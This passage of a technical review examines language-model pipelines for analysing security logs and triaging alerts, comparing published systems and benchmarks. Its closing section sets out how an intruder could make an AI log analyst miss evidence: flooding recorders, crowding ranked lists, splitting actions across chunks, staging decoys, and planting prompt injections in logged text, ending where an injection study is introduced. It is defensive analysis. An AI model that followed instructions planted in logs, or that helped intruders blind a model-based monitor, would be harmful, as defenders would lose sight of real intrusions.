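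5. Starting from the processes and files linked to those commands, the software adds connected events, nearest first, up to a limit of 500.
6. The language model reads these events together with a profile of how often similar commands ran during normal operation. It then names the malicious files, processes and addresses and describes the attack.

In the running example, SHIELD's first step would drop the backup account that connects the five events unless it appeared in a command line, because the listed fields don't include a user account. The login and the scheduled task can share a half-hour window, but the other three events need one each, so with a limit of three windows SHIELD would lose at least one of the five. A window of filtered lines would hold about 2,080 events and its score would be an average over about 208 of them, so one very strange login would hardly change it.

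The grouping in step 3 keeps logins from different addresses apart, because the address is one of the fields it compares. But it can lose the order of events. In the credential file example, it would merge all three reads even if a new process had written to the file before the third read, so it lacks the guarantee of full dependence preservation.

Step 4 considers only command lines, because Sun and colleagues found that these gave more trustworthy evidence, so the 03:12 login could not be a starting point. The login could still make the final selection through the scheduled task, but only if the graph connects the two closely enough for the login to be among the first 500 events.

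The table shows the results with SHIELD's default language model, DeepSeek-R1. The CADETS, THEIA and TRACE logs come from a DARPA exercise, and the other three from a simulated company network. An entity is a process, a file or a network address.

| Log | Malicious entities | Found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 47 | 15 | 0 |
| THEIA | 123 | 68 | 3 |
| TRACE | 756 | 722 | 3 |
| HW17 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
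| HW20 | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| WIN10 | 136 | 29 | 42 |

SHIELD was very precise on the DARPA logs, but on four of the six logs it missed more than 40 percent of the malicious entities. Its results may still be more useful to an analyst than more complete ones. MAGIC, a detector that analyzes the whole provenance graph, found 46 of the 47 malicious entities in CADETS but also flagged 79,801 harmless ones. An analyst could check the 15 entities SHIELD flagged in an afternoon and start a wider search from them.

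Many of the misses have a common cause. In THEIA, 50 of the 55 missed entities ran the same command, which the log recorded without its arguments. The effect was even larger on m6, a log from the ATLASv2 collection, where Sun and colleagues counted events instead of entities. One Firefox command line appeared in 770 malicious events. DeepSeek-R1 found only 40 of the log's 1,083 malicious events, while Llama 3.3 found 877. The paper's main results list 877 for SHIELD on this log, although DeepSeek-R1 is the stated default.

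Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for random guessing. On the THEIA log of 9.5 million events, removing either the window filter or the evidence selection (steps 3 to 5) made the input too long for the model, so neither version could be scored. On the small HW20 log, removing the window filter made no difference, but removing the evidence selection lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.34. Narrowing the input therefore helped the model even though the full log fitted in its context window.

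The same evidence selection step lowered precision from 0.96 to 0.88 on s1, a log from ATLASv2, because it removed malicious events, according to Sun and colleagues. Their ablation table lists almost the same coefficient with the step (0.8339) as without it (0.8336). But the first figure is probably a copying error, because another table gives 0.8339 as the full system's recall and 0.7654 as its coefficient. If so, removing the step raised the coefficient from 0.7654 to 0.8336.

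No test removed only the grouping of events, so the effect of discarding their individual times is unknown. Lowering the limit on connected events made results on THEIA much worse because relevant events no longer fitted. The profile of normal behavior was just as important. Without it, SHIELD missed 119 of the 123 malicious entities in THEIA, compared with 55 in the full system. Removing the profile takes nothing out of the selected events, so the model evidently needed the profile to recognize much of the evidence it was given.

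In a robustness test, Sun and colleagues added up to 4,000 fake events to the CADETS log. SHIELD then found 14 malicious entities instead of 15 and produced three false positives instead of none. But this kind of attack was designed to mislead graph-based detectors and did not specifically target the limit of three windows or the choice of command lines.

### A rolling summary of tool output

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that isolates the summarizer's effect. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incident scenarios with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior security analysts. The evidence includes network recordings, copies of computer memory, malicious files and some logs. An agent answers the questions one at a time by running analysis programs from a command line.

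These programs can produce very long output. After each command, the model directing the investigation summarizes the output for its own later use. If the output exceeds a limit, such as 64,000 tokens, the software splits it into segments, and the model carries a rolling summary from one to the next. Summarizing this output is easier than writing a daily log report because the model receives the current question and the reason for running the command, which give it some idea of what to keep. The original evidence also remains available, so the agent can run a narrower command if a summary seems incomplete.

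The best models answered most questions but completely solved only a minority of incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 82 percent of the questions per scenario and fully solved 8 of the 25 scenarios, while GPT-5 averaged 81 percent and fully solved 5. Both models failed most often because one answer depended on another. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from a network recording cannot answer later questions about that document.

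Jajodia and colleagues ran three of the models with and without the summarizer. Each cell shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly, first with the summarizer and then without it.

| Type of evidence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 70.0 / 54.3 | 57.0 / 37.1 | 76.3 / 64.9 |
| Malicious files | 68.9 / 56.4 | 58.9 / 43.3 | 75.7 / 77.2 |
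| Network recordings | 68.6 / 48.2 | 50.6 / 36.0 | 88.4 / 82.1 |
| Emails, logs and other evidence | 80.7 / 48.8 | 72.6 / 37.9 | 80.5 / 81.0 |

Much of the gain for the two older models came from staying within their context windows. Without the summarizer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded its context window in 7 scenarios and GPT-4o in 11. But Claude also gained 12.5 points on malicious files, where it never exceeded the window.

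GPT-5 gives the clearest evidence because its 400,000-token window could hold every scenario without summaries. With summaries, it still answered about seven more of the 60 memory questions correctly, and five or six more of the 87 questions on network recordings. Those two categories produce the longest output. On malicious files, where the output is usually short, it answered about one fewer question correctly with summaries. This suggests that summarizing long output can help even when a model could read all of it. The evidence is limited, since Jajodia and colleagues repeated the main tests only for the two older models and found that GPT-4o's scores varied noticeably on harder tasks.

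Alert triage was easier. The researchers cut network recordings into segments of about 10,000 packets and asked the agent whether an alert about a segment was genuine. GPT-5 judged 132 of 135 alerts correctly, missing 3 of the 55 genuine ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one genuine alert but accepted 7 of the 80 false ones. Each alert gave the addresses and time to investigate, so the agent did not have to work out where to look. About 40 percent of the alerts were genuine, probably a far higher share than most security teams see in their daily work.

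Jajodia and colleagues conclude from the agent's scores that the summarizer keeps the important details, but they did not check what each summary left out. The scores depend only on the 229 questions, so if a summary of network traffic omitted a suspicious connection that none of the questions concerned, the agent's score would be the same.

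## Experiments that compare a fixed summary with searching the logs

SIABench paired each alert with the evidence needed to judge it, so the agent never had to find the right part of a large log. In a working SIEM, a model can either read a summary prepared by software or search the database itself. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two approaches or record what models conclude when a search finds nothing.

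### Top counts and queries

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tested four small models at the University of Oslo on two half-hour recordings from the same web server. During one recording, an intruder scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in. The other contained only ordinary activity. Each test started with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

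In the first condition, the model received the alert and an overview of the records from Suricata, a program that checks network traffic for known signs of attack. The overview gave the number of events and alerts, and the most common alert types, source addresses and destination addresses. The model then had to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain.

In the second condition, one model call used the same overview to plan searches. It could choose up to four prepared database queries and write one of its own, and it had to include a text search of other logs, such as the record of logins. Software ran the searches, a second call summarized the results, and a third gave a verdict from that summary alone. The third call could also request one more round.

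Eilertsen and colleagues ran each model 100 times on each recording. Each cell in the table shows how many runs ended in a verdict of malicious, benign and uncertain, in that order.

| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with searches | Ordinary activity, overview only | Ordinary activity, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
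| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

No model called the attack malicious from the overview, but when they could search the logs, the models did so in 81 to 100 percent of runs. The table shows that, from the overview, only Gemma always answered "benign". GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain", and Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 99 of 100 runs. Eilertsen and colleagues nevertheless write that all the models wrongly classified the attack as benign from the overview, and Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reports that the models missed it.

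The distinction matters because a company would normally have an analyst look at an uncertain alert. With only the overview, GPT-5-mini would have sent the attack to an analyst every time, but it would also have sent every false alarm, so it would have saved no work. Still, "uncertain" was a reasonable answer because the overview contained little evidence either way.

The overview covered only Suricata's records, while the text search also covered the login records. Sample output from the second condition cites 286 failed logins to a single account. These failures probably determined the verdict, and the models in the first condition apparently never received them. Help Net Security describes both conditions as using the same data and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the models, but a fixed summary with one extra line giving the number of failed logins might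 have done nearly as well on this attack. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test such a summary.

The attack also suited the searches. The paper describes several prepared queries, including three that rank alert types or addresses by frequency, one that lists web pages with counts, and one that finds alerts whose text matches a pattern. The software limited every database query to five rows. The model had instructions to look for repeated login failures, with "failure" as a suggested search word. There were 286 such failures, so the search was very unlikely to miss them.

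The 03:12 login in the running example would be much harder to find. It succeeded, so a search for failures would not match it, and its address appears only once, so it would not be in a list of the five most frequent. The model would have to search for the backup account by name or ask which addresses were new, and nothing in the overview would suggest either. A half-hour window around the login would also exclude the credential read, the connection to the second host and the upload.

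All 100 runs per model repeat the same attack, so they don't make success on such an event more likely. They measure how consistently a model handles one recording, not what share of other attacks it would find.

A limit on rows can also make a model stop searching too early. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes office agents whose search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in the tools' documentation. When a search returned five calendar events, the agent answered as if there were no others. Reporting the total number of matches should help. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that an agent can tell how many records match if a lookup returns one record and a total, but not if it returns only the first match. A model that receives five logins marked "5 of 4,000" at least has a reason to narrow its search.

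### Searches that return nothing

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested log searching on many more alerts. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of logs into a working SIEM. The logs come from a later version of the collection the Oslo group used. The model receives one alert, searches for related alerts and events, and must then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. It has tools to follow an address or username, count events, and look for rare combinations and spikes.

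Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to attacks. Tsegai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on every alert in five ways.

| Approach | Procedure | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a review of its own decision | 115 |
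| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions and a revised decision | 158 |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the published scores and the total of 602 misses. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest approach, missed the fewest attack alerts but still missed 40.4 percent of them. Reviewing decisions made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Self-Refine retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 changes, so most of its changes only reinterpreted evidence it already had.

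Misses were far more common when the searches returned nothing. ReAct dismissed the attack alert in 69 of the 70 investigations where none of its searches found a record (98.6 percent), and in 47 of the 155 where at least one did (30.3 percent). The gap was smaller for Direct-Prompt, which dismissed 80.0 percent of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 27.6 percent when they found some. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records.

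A search that finds nothing shows only that no log entries matched that query. Suppose a model investigating the running example searches for failed logins to the backup account between 03:00 and 03:30 and finds none. The result is correct because the intruder had the right password, but it doesn't show that the 03:12 login was legitimate. A search with a misspelled account name or the wrong hour would also find nothing.

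Most alerts in the benchmark are harmless, so dismissing one after an empty search is usually correct. The five approaches did this correctly 937 times and wrongly 211 times. Attacks made up 18 percent of these dismissed alerts, the same as their share of all alerts, so the dismissals were about as accurate as if the alerts had been picked at random.

Empty search results are associated with more dismissals, but they may not have caused all of the extra ones. Some attacks leave only one event, which makes them harder to search for and to recognize from the alert. A model that already considers an alert harmless may also search less carefully. ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 alerts. If the empty results caused the whole difference, it would have dismissed about 21 of them had its searches found records, but the true effect could be much smaller.

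Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control. The dismissal rate for these alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between searches that found records and searches that found none. But all five approaches dismissed nearly all harmless alerts, so an empty result could have raised the rate only slightly. The control therefore can't rule out that the attack alerts with empty searches were simply harder. A better test would rerun the same investigations and withhold the search results from a random half of them.

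In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that contained the answers to general knowledge questions, then varied only what the search tool returned. On one set of questions, Qwen3 8B answered "unknown" 15 percent of the time when the tool returned irrelevant passages and 86 percent when it returned an empty list. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 16 and 25 percent. Empty results can thus change a model's answer, though the effect was much larger for Qwen3 8B.

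The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely changed their answers even when the tool explicitly reported that it had found nothing reliable. They usually answered from memory. A finding about how GPT-4.1 handles empty results may therefore not hold for current models.

The results also depend on which answers a model can give. The agents in that experiment could answer "unknown", and the models in the Oslo experiment could answer "uncertain". ALERT-BENCH allows only dismissal or escalation, so a model that has found nothing must choose one, and under the five approaches it usually chose dismissal. Allowing a third answer, or escalating by default, would avoid some of these misses but give analysts more work.

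Better handling of empty results would also fail to prevent most of the misses, because in 391 of the 602, at least one search had found records. In those cases the model either retrieved the wrong records or misjudged the ones it had.

### A higher bar for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. It divides the work among three model roles and one ordinary program:

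1. The software opens a ledger containing the alert. Later steps can add entries to the ledger but cannot overwrite it.
2. The Strategist, a model, requests up to five searches. The Executor, a program without a model, runs them and records each result as matching records, an empty result or a failed search.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed decision and cites the ledger entries that support it. It must treat an empty result as an open question unless the result establishes a harmless explanation.
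4. The Adversary, in a separate model call, checks the proposal against the evidence without access to the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that something specific is missing.
5. The Judge, in another call, decides. Escalation requires concrete evidence of an attack. Dismissal requires a positive reason to consider the activity harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can order another round, up to a maximum of three.

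The ledger leaves out part of each search result because the Executor keeps only selected fields. The Strategist receives the newest result in full and earlier ones as short summaries, but the earlier entries remain in the ledger.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent. It escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts, close to the minimum of 18.0 percent needed to escalate every attack, and only about 12 of its roughly 230 escalations were false. The five earlier approaches escalated 8.5 to 14.0 percent. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, and the earlier approaches cost 2 to 11 cents.

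The Strategist's proposals already had the 3.1 percent miss rate before the independent challenge, so the challenge did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never ordered a second round in the GPT-4.1 runs. The later roles therefore only reduced false alarms.

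A separate test on 300 alerts gave a similar result. The Strategist on its own found 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. Its F1 score was 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable on that sample.

The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the improvement. They state that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, that the alert may contain the only sign of a scan, and that finding no related events is not evidence that the activity is harmless. They also tell the model to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little. Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations had any empty search result, compared with 97 to 208 for each earlier approach. AIDA still missed four of those ten attacks. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the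 new instructions separately from the ledger and the Executor, so a company might get most of the benefit from better instructions alone.

The scenario used to test AIDA gives little evidence about harder cases. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule fired on any ordinary activity in the sample. A fixed policy of escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA without running any searches. The same policy would fail on a network where ordinary visitors cause the same errors.

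Most of these alerts also describe the same few scans, so missing one alert does not necessarily mean missing an intrusion. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from a search for hidden web directories and 47 of the 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, so an analyst would have learned of both scans. Only two alerts recorded an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is closer to the decisive events in the running example, and AIDA missed one of them.

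Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including data theft. AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The alert it missed came from a search for hidden directories, in which the intruder requested many different web addresses. The Strategist searched for the address named in the alert, which appeared nowhere else, so the search returned only the alert itself, and all three roles agreed on the wrong decision. Searching for the machine that sent the requests should have revealed the others. A rare value can therefore be a poor search term even when it is the best clue in an alert. Counting empty results would not reveal this mistake, because the search did return a record.

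### Attacks that no query anticipates

Another design searches summaries produced by prepared queries instead of the log itself. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of queries for signs of an intrusion, such as suspicious certificates, file downloads and high-traffic connections. Each query selects matching events, then counts and ranks them. For each question about the incident, the software retrieves the seven results closest to it in meaning, and the model answers from those.

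In one test case, the queries reduced 3,694 events to short lists. One list showed that malware alerts involved an internal address, another linked that address to a user account, and a third showed that the same address had downloaded a script from an outside server. Because every list included the address, the model could connect the events even though the software had merged individual events into counts.

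Cadet and colleagues tested eight models on 17 recordings of malware infections, with 129 questions such as which machine the malware had infected and which outside servers controlled it. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94 percent of the expected answers on average, DeepSeek V3 found 89 percent, and four OpenAI models found between 64 and 69 percent. Claude's score was only 39 percent with one retrieved result per question and 72 percent with three. Going from seven results to fourteen did not improve the score further.

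In a comparison on one recording, Claude found all the expected answers with the prepared queries and half of them from raw logs. But the raw-log version received only the first 158 of 3,694 events, mostly from before the attack, because no more would fit. The comparison shows that selected evidence works better than a small first portion of a log, but not that prepared queries beat reading the whole log in chunks. Cadet and colleagues did not test chunked reading, which they estimated would take 192 model calls instead of 8.

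Some misses were traced to gaps in the query library. One query kept the ten most frequent addresses and dropped an eleventh that belonged to the attackers. In a separate test on an attack against a Windows network, the best models found 25 of 26 steps. A filter on login records had removed the missing step, so no model received it.

A third gap would have been worse because it would have hidden the whole path of infection in one recording. Many security teams exclude Google's service addresses from searches because they produce so much harmless traffic, but the malware's installer in this recording was stored on a Google service. Cadet and colleagues noticed this, narrowed the exclusion and added two queries. They developed the query library by checking it against known attacks of the types they tested, so the 94 percent score is for a library already adapted to those attacks. Performance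 on an unfamiliar attack could be much lower.

The two query libraries together cover 16 of the roughly 200 techniques in ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of intruders' methods. An attack that uses other techniques may still be detected, because an intrusion usually takes several steps and one step that the queries cover may be enough to start an investigation. In the running example, the query for high-volume connections could pick up the 22:30 upload. The 03:12 login is less likely to be found, because the published login query keeps only the 20 accounts with the most events and would drop a rarely used backup account along with the unfamiliar address.

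If no query retrieves an event, the model may have no indication that anything is missing, because the software still returns the seven closest results, however little they have to do with the attack. Chandradevan and colleagues point out that when a search tool always returns its closest matches, a failed search looks exactly like a successful one. The model is instructed to answer "Not found in provided data" when the evidence is insufficient. That wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the log contains no such event, and the model has no way to check whether it does.

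Researchers could measure this risk by removing one query from the library and rerunning the recordings that depend on it. Cadet and colleagues did not report such a test. A model that can write its own queries against the raw log, as the Oslo system allows to a limited extent, could get around gaps in the library, but it would still need a clue that led it to the right query. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without any hints, and the leading models of the time failed badly.

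## How an intruder can shape logs so that evidence is dropped

A gap in a query library or a badly placed chunk boundary can lose evidence by accident. An intruder can also cause such losses deliberately, because the intruder's actions produce part of the log.

### What the intruder controls

An intruder controls the number and timing of their actions and some of the text that the log records about them. A web server, for example, logs the address of the requested page and the name of the browser as the visitor sends them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud services, notes that an intruder can also choose the names of stored files. It recommends that designers assume an intruder writes some of the text the model will read. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a program that rewrites log lines as plain sentences and looks for anomalies,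 assumes that the intruder can choose variable values such as addresses and filenames but cannot alter the template, which is the fixed wording around them.

The intruder usually cannot change the pre-filter, the chunk size or the prompt, or delete lines that have already reached the SIEM, unless they take over the operating system. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) concluded that recent audit systems meant to withstand such an intruder log too slowly to produce entries for the vast majority of attack events. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual machines, distinguishes deleting or falsifying records from imitating normal behavior, which can evade detection even though every record is accurate. An intruder who relies on compression to lose the evidence also doesn't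 need to falsify records.

| Step | What the intruder can exploit | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | More events than the recorder can handle | Separate computing resources for each process | Shown on audit software |
| Ranked selection | Harmless oddities that fill the list | A limit on how much one source can fill | Shown on an older detector |
| Templates and averages | Actions that look routine | Comparison with the account's own history | Shown on older detectors |
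| Chunking | Related actions far apart | Grouping by account, facts carried forward | Inferred |
| Summary | A conspicuous decoy | A separate finding for each account and machine | Inferred |
| Any model call | Text that the model treats as an instruction | Marking and cleaning untrusted text | Shown on a language model |

### Overloading the recorder

Common Linux audit programs use one collector for the events of all processes. If a process generates events faster than the collector can handle, the collector must drop events or take computing time from other programs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, call such a process a super producer. An intruder doesn't need administrator rights to create one, since sending heavy traffic to a demanding website can be enough.

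Jiang and colleagues first measured how many events three audit programs lost under an artificial load. On machines with 32 processor cores, Sysdig dropped more than 98 percent of events, LTTng dropped 60 to 72 percent, and Linux Audit dropped nearly all. On machines with one core, Sysdig dropped about a third and LTTng dropped none.

Jiang and colleagues then staged a more realistic attack on a server that hosted two websites belonging to different users. Heavy traffic to one site overloaded the audit program, and the attacker then broke into the other site. An attempt succeeded if the audit program recorded nothing about the connection the attacker used to control that site. In 120 attempts against each program, Linux Audit and Sysdig missed the connection every time, and LTTng missed it 107 times. Limiting each site's share of computing time hardly helped, because the sites still shared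 one collector. With these limits, Sysdig missed 115 of 120 connections, and the results for the other two programs did not change. Jiang and colleagues describe all these success rates as above 90 percent, although 107 of 120 is 89 percent.

Larger buffers did not solve the problem. With the largest buffers the machines could support, Sysdig still dropped 86 to 88 percent of events on 32 cores, and LTTng dropped about half. Running causality-preserved reduction inside the recorder removed more than 70 percent of the events, but it was so slow that it blocked the applications being monitored.

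The proposed fix, NoDrop, makes each thread (a unit of work within a process) use its own share of computing time to handle the events it generates. A super producer then slows itself down instead of causing other processes' records to be dropped. In the tests, NoDrop lost no events and recorded the attacker's connection in all 120 attempts. It added an average overhead of 6.58 percent to applications, less than Sysdig did. NoDrop still depends on an intact operating system.

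These tests did not involve a language model. But if the intruder in the running example overloaded the collector before the 15:05 connection to the second host, a model reading the log later would have no record of that connection and might mistake the gap for a quiet period. Giving the model the number of events the collector dropped would at least show that the log is incomplete. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) points out that traditional logs have no cryptographic guarantee of complete collection, and proposes a format whose records software can verify. In its tests, the format exposed all 500 deliberate changes to stored records. That result doesn't show how well the format would reveal events that an overloaded collector never stored.

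### Filling a ranked list

In a mimicry attack, an intruder makes malicious activity resemble normal use. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested this against five detectors that reduce a large provenance graph to a short numerical description and compare it with those of normal recordings. The attacker left the original attack unchanged and surrounded it with actions copied from ordinary activity.

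The table shows how many links the attacker had to add to evade three of the detectors. The first set of recordings contains a browser attack, and the second comes from the DARPA exercise. The percentages compare the added links with the average normal recording in the first set and with all activity in the second.

| Detector | What it uses from the graph | Browser recordings | DARPA recording |
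|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All small neighborhoods, weighted equally | Up to 300,000 (about 100%) | 80,000 (under 2%) |
| Unicorn | The frequency of each kind of neighborhood | 40,000 (14%) | 80,000 (under 2%) |
| ProvDetector | A fixed number of the most unusual paths | 9,000 (3%) | 10,000 (0.2%) |

The attacker evaded all five detectors in every case, but the tests covered very few kinds of attack. The 100 attack recordings in the first set repeat one browser attack, and the test on the second set used only one intrusion. The researchers also had to write their own versions of some detectors, including ProvDetector.

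ProvDetector most closely resembles the selection step of a language-model pipeline. It ranks paths through the graph by how unusual they are and keeps only a fixed number from the top. The attacker added harmless paths that ranked above the attack's own, until none of the attack's paths were kept. Goyal and colleagues predict that the effort required would stay constant even for a graph covering months or years, because the number of paths kept does not change.

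Language-model pipelines also have fixed limits. SHIELD keeps at most three half-hour windows, the Oslo system returns at most five rows per query, and every context window has a maximum size. By contacting enough harmless addresses, an intruder could push an address that would reveal the intrusion off a top-ten list, such as the one in Cadet and colleagues' query library. This is an inference from how the limits work, since Goyal's group did not include a language model in its experiment.

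A pipeline can make it harder for an intruder to displace evidence by limiting how many places on the list a single account, process or machine can occupy. The intruder then has to generate noise from several sources, which requires controlling more accounts or machines. Rules that match individual suspicious actions also help, because adding other events doesn't stop them from matching. Goyal and colleagues note that such rules tend to produce many false alarms, so a pipeline would need to reserve some of the input for the matches without letting them fill it.

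### Looking like routine activity

StreamSpot and Unicorn failed because they classified the recording as a whole. Adding normal activity reduced the attack's share of the result until the recording looked normal. SHIELD's window filter might have a similar weakness, since it averages the most unusual 10 percent of events in each window. Extra routine events enlarge that group to include less unusual events, which lowers the average.

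Goyal and colleagues suggest judging individual processes, files and links, and tying each action to its root cause. Later results in *ProvAgent* (2026) support this approach. The paper describes a system that learns what behavior to expect from each kind of process or other object, then passes suspicious activity to a group of language-model agents. Detection remained stable when its developers used the published mimicry code on the CADETS log. They say the added behavior increased suspicion when it didn't fit the object's identity. They tested only the detector, so the result doesn't show whether the added behavior would mislead the agents.

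*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) also found that mimicry reduced a newer detector's scores only modestly and did not conceal the malicious behavior. But the attacker added 1,000 to 5,000 links, fewer than any successful attack in the table required. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban agree that newer detectors are harder to evade by changing only how often events occur, because they also use the order of events and the context of each object.

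An intruder can also carry out the attack itself through ordinary actions. According to Nasr and colleagues, replacing rare malicious events with sequences of common ones worked against earlier detectors. *SoK* reports an analysis in which small changes to commands evaded many public detection rules. The intruder in the running example similarly uses the correct password and an ordinary scheduled task, and templates then group these events with harmless ones.

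The best countermeasure, as suggested earlier, is to check each action against the account's history before masking it. ProvAgent's result gives some support to this, but the check helps only if the history is free of intruder activity. An intruder who acts slowly enough could become part of the history used to judge later actions. NLLog reduces this risk by calculating each word's rarity from training logs and keeping those values fixed during use, so a sudden flood of messages cannot make the intruder's wording look common. Its developers also tested deliberate poisoning of these values and do not claim full robustness.

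Routine-looking actions may also leave nothing for an investigator's search to match. This is a bigger problem if the model dismisses alerts after empty searches. The system by Tsegai and colleagues requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and this problem is another reason for that rule.

### Spreading actions across chunks

An intruder can keep related actions out of the same chunk by waiting between them. If the software cuts chunks by line count, the intruder can add noise instead of waiting longer. In the running example, if noise doubled the number of lines passing the filter throughout the day, the gap between the 03:12 login and the 03:20 scheduled task would grow from about 556 lines to more than 1,100, so the two events could not share a 1,000-line chunk.

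Noise also makes a model rewrite a rolling summary more often. If the login has a 99 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, as assumed earlier, the doubled volume would lower its chance of remaining at the end of the day from 42 to about 18 percent. An intruder could cause this loss without knowing where the boundaries fall.

These effects on language-model pipelines are inferences, but the older mimicry experiments relied on a similar limit. The detectors examined only a few steps around each object in the graph, so Goyal's group could place the added activity far enough from the point of entry that the detectors no longer connected it with the compromised process, even though the full graph still contained the connection. NLLog has a related limit because it analyzes which events occur and how often, but not their order. Its developers exclude attacks in which only the order of otherwise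 harmless events is suspicious, and recommend running another detector alongside it for those.

Sorting events by account or machine before chunking would undo much of the separation, unless the intruder switches accounts. Ordinary software could also keep a list of facts such as "backup account used from a new address" and include it with every later chunk that mentions the account. Unlike a rolling summary, this list would not depend on a model deciding at every step whether to keep each fact. But it would take up some of the context window, and an intruder could try to fill the list with trivial facts.

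If software cuts the input to fit the context window, a single overlong entry can also push out the instructions that protect the model while the intruder's own text remains. *SecureCAI* (2026), which presents a security assistant designed to resist prompt injection, lists this as one of six kinds of attack. Limiting the length of each field and reserving space for the instructions should prevent it, but the field limit may also cut off evidence, such as the commands hidden in the web request described earlier. Keeping a pointer to the full entry would let the model retrieve that evidence.

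### Drawing attention to a decoy

A summary has limited space, and a reduce step that ranks findings by urgency gives most of that space to whatever looks worst. An intruder could exploit this by launching a real but unimportant attack, such as a noisy scan of the company's website, while the stolen account uploads data elsewhere. The summary would correctly describe the scan, but the note about a "large outbound transfer, probably backup" would be even less likely to appear in it. An analyst might then think the summary had explained the day's main incident.

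Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that used flooding or a decoy of this kind to make a language-model log analyst omit evidence. Such tests may exist elsewhere, including inside companies. The test of SHIELD with fake events is the closest, but it measured resistance to an attack on graph detectors. Eilertsen and colleagues list robustness against attackers as future work.

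Some developers acknowledge the problem but have not measured it. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an agent that traces attacks backward by repeatedly querying logs and filtering the results. The agent can handle queries that return nothing, but its developers say it has no robust way to adjust when queries return too much noise, such as redundant system logs. They also warn that misleading text in recorded command lines could interfere with the model's reasoning.

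*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a study in which attackers used crafted requests to plant misleading data in monitoring records. Language-model agents that managed computer systems acted on the data and compromised the systems they were supposed to maintain. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance. The study doesn't establish that a genuine, conspicuous event will make a model overlook a quiet one. The cleaning method might not help against a real scan, because the records of the scan would be accurate.

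A reduce step could counter decoys by reporting on each account and machine separately, so that a scan of the web server doesn't take up space needed to report on the backup account. The software could also run the reduce step again without the notes on the main incident and ask the model what remains unexplained. Both measures require extra model calls and may produce more false reports.

### Instructions hidden in the log

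Prompt injection differs from noise and mimicry because the intruder writes text that the model treats as an instruction. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested it on GPT-4o mini. Their attacker has no password and no access to the company's network, but can send requests to its public services. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but does not know the model's prompt.

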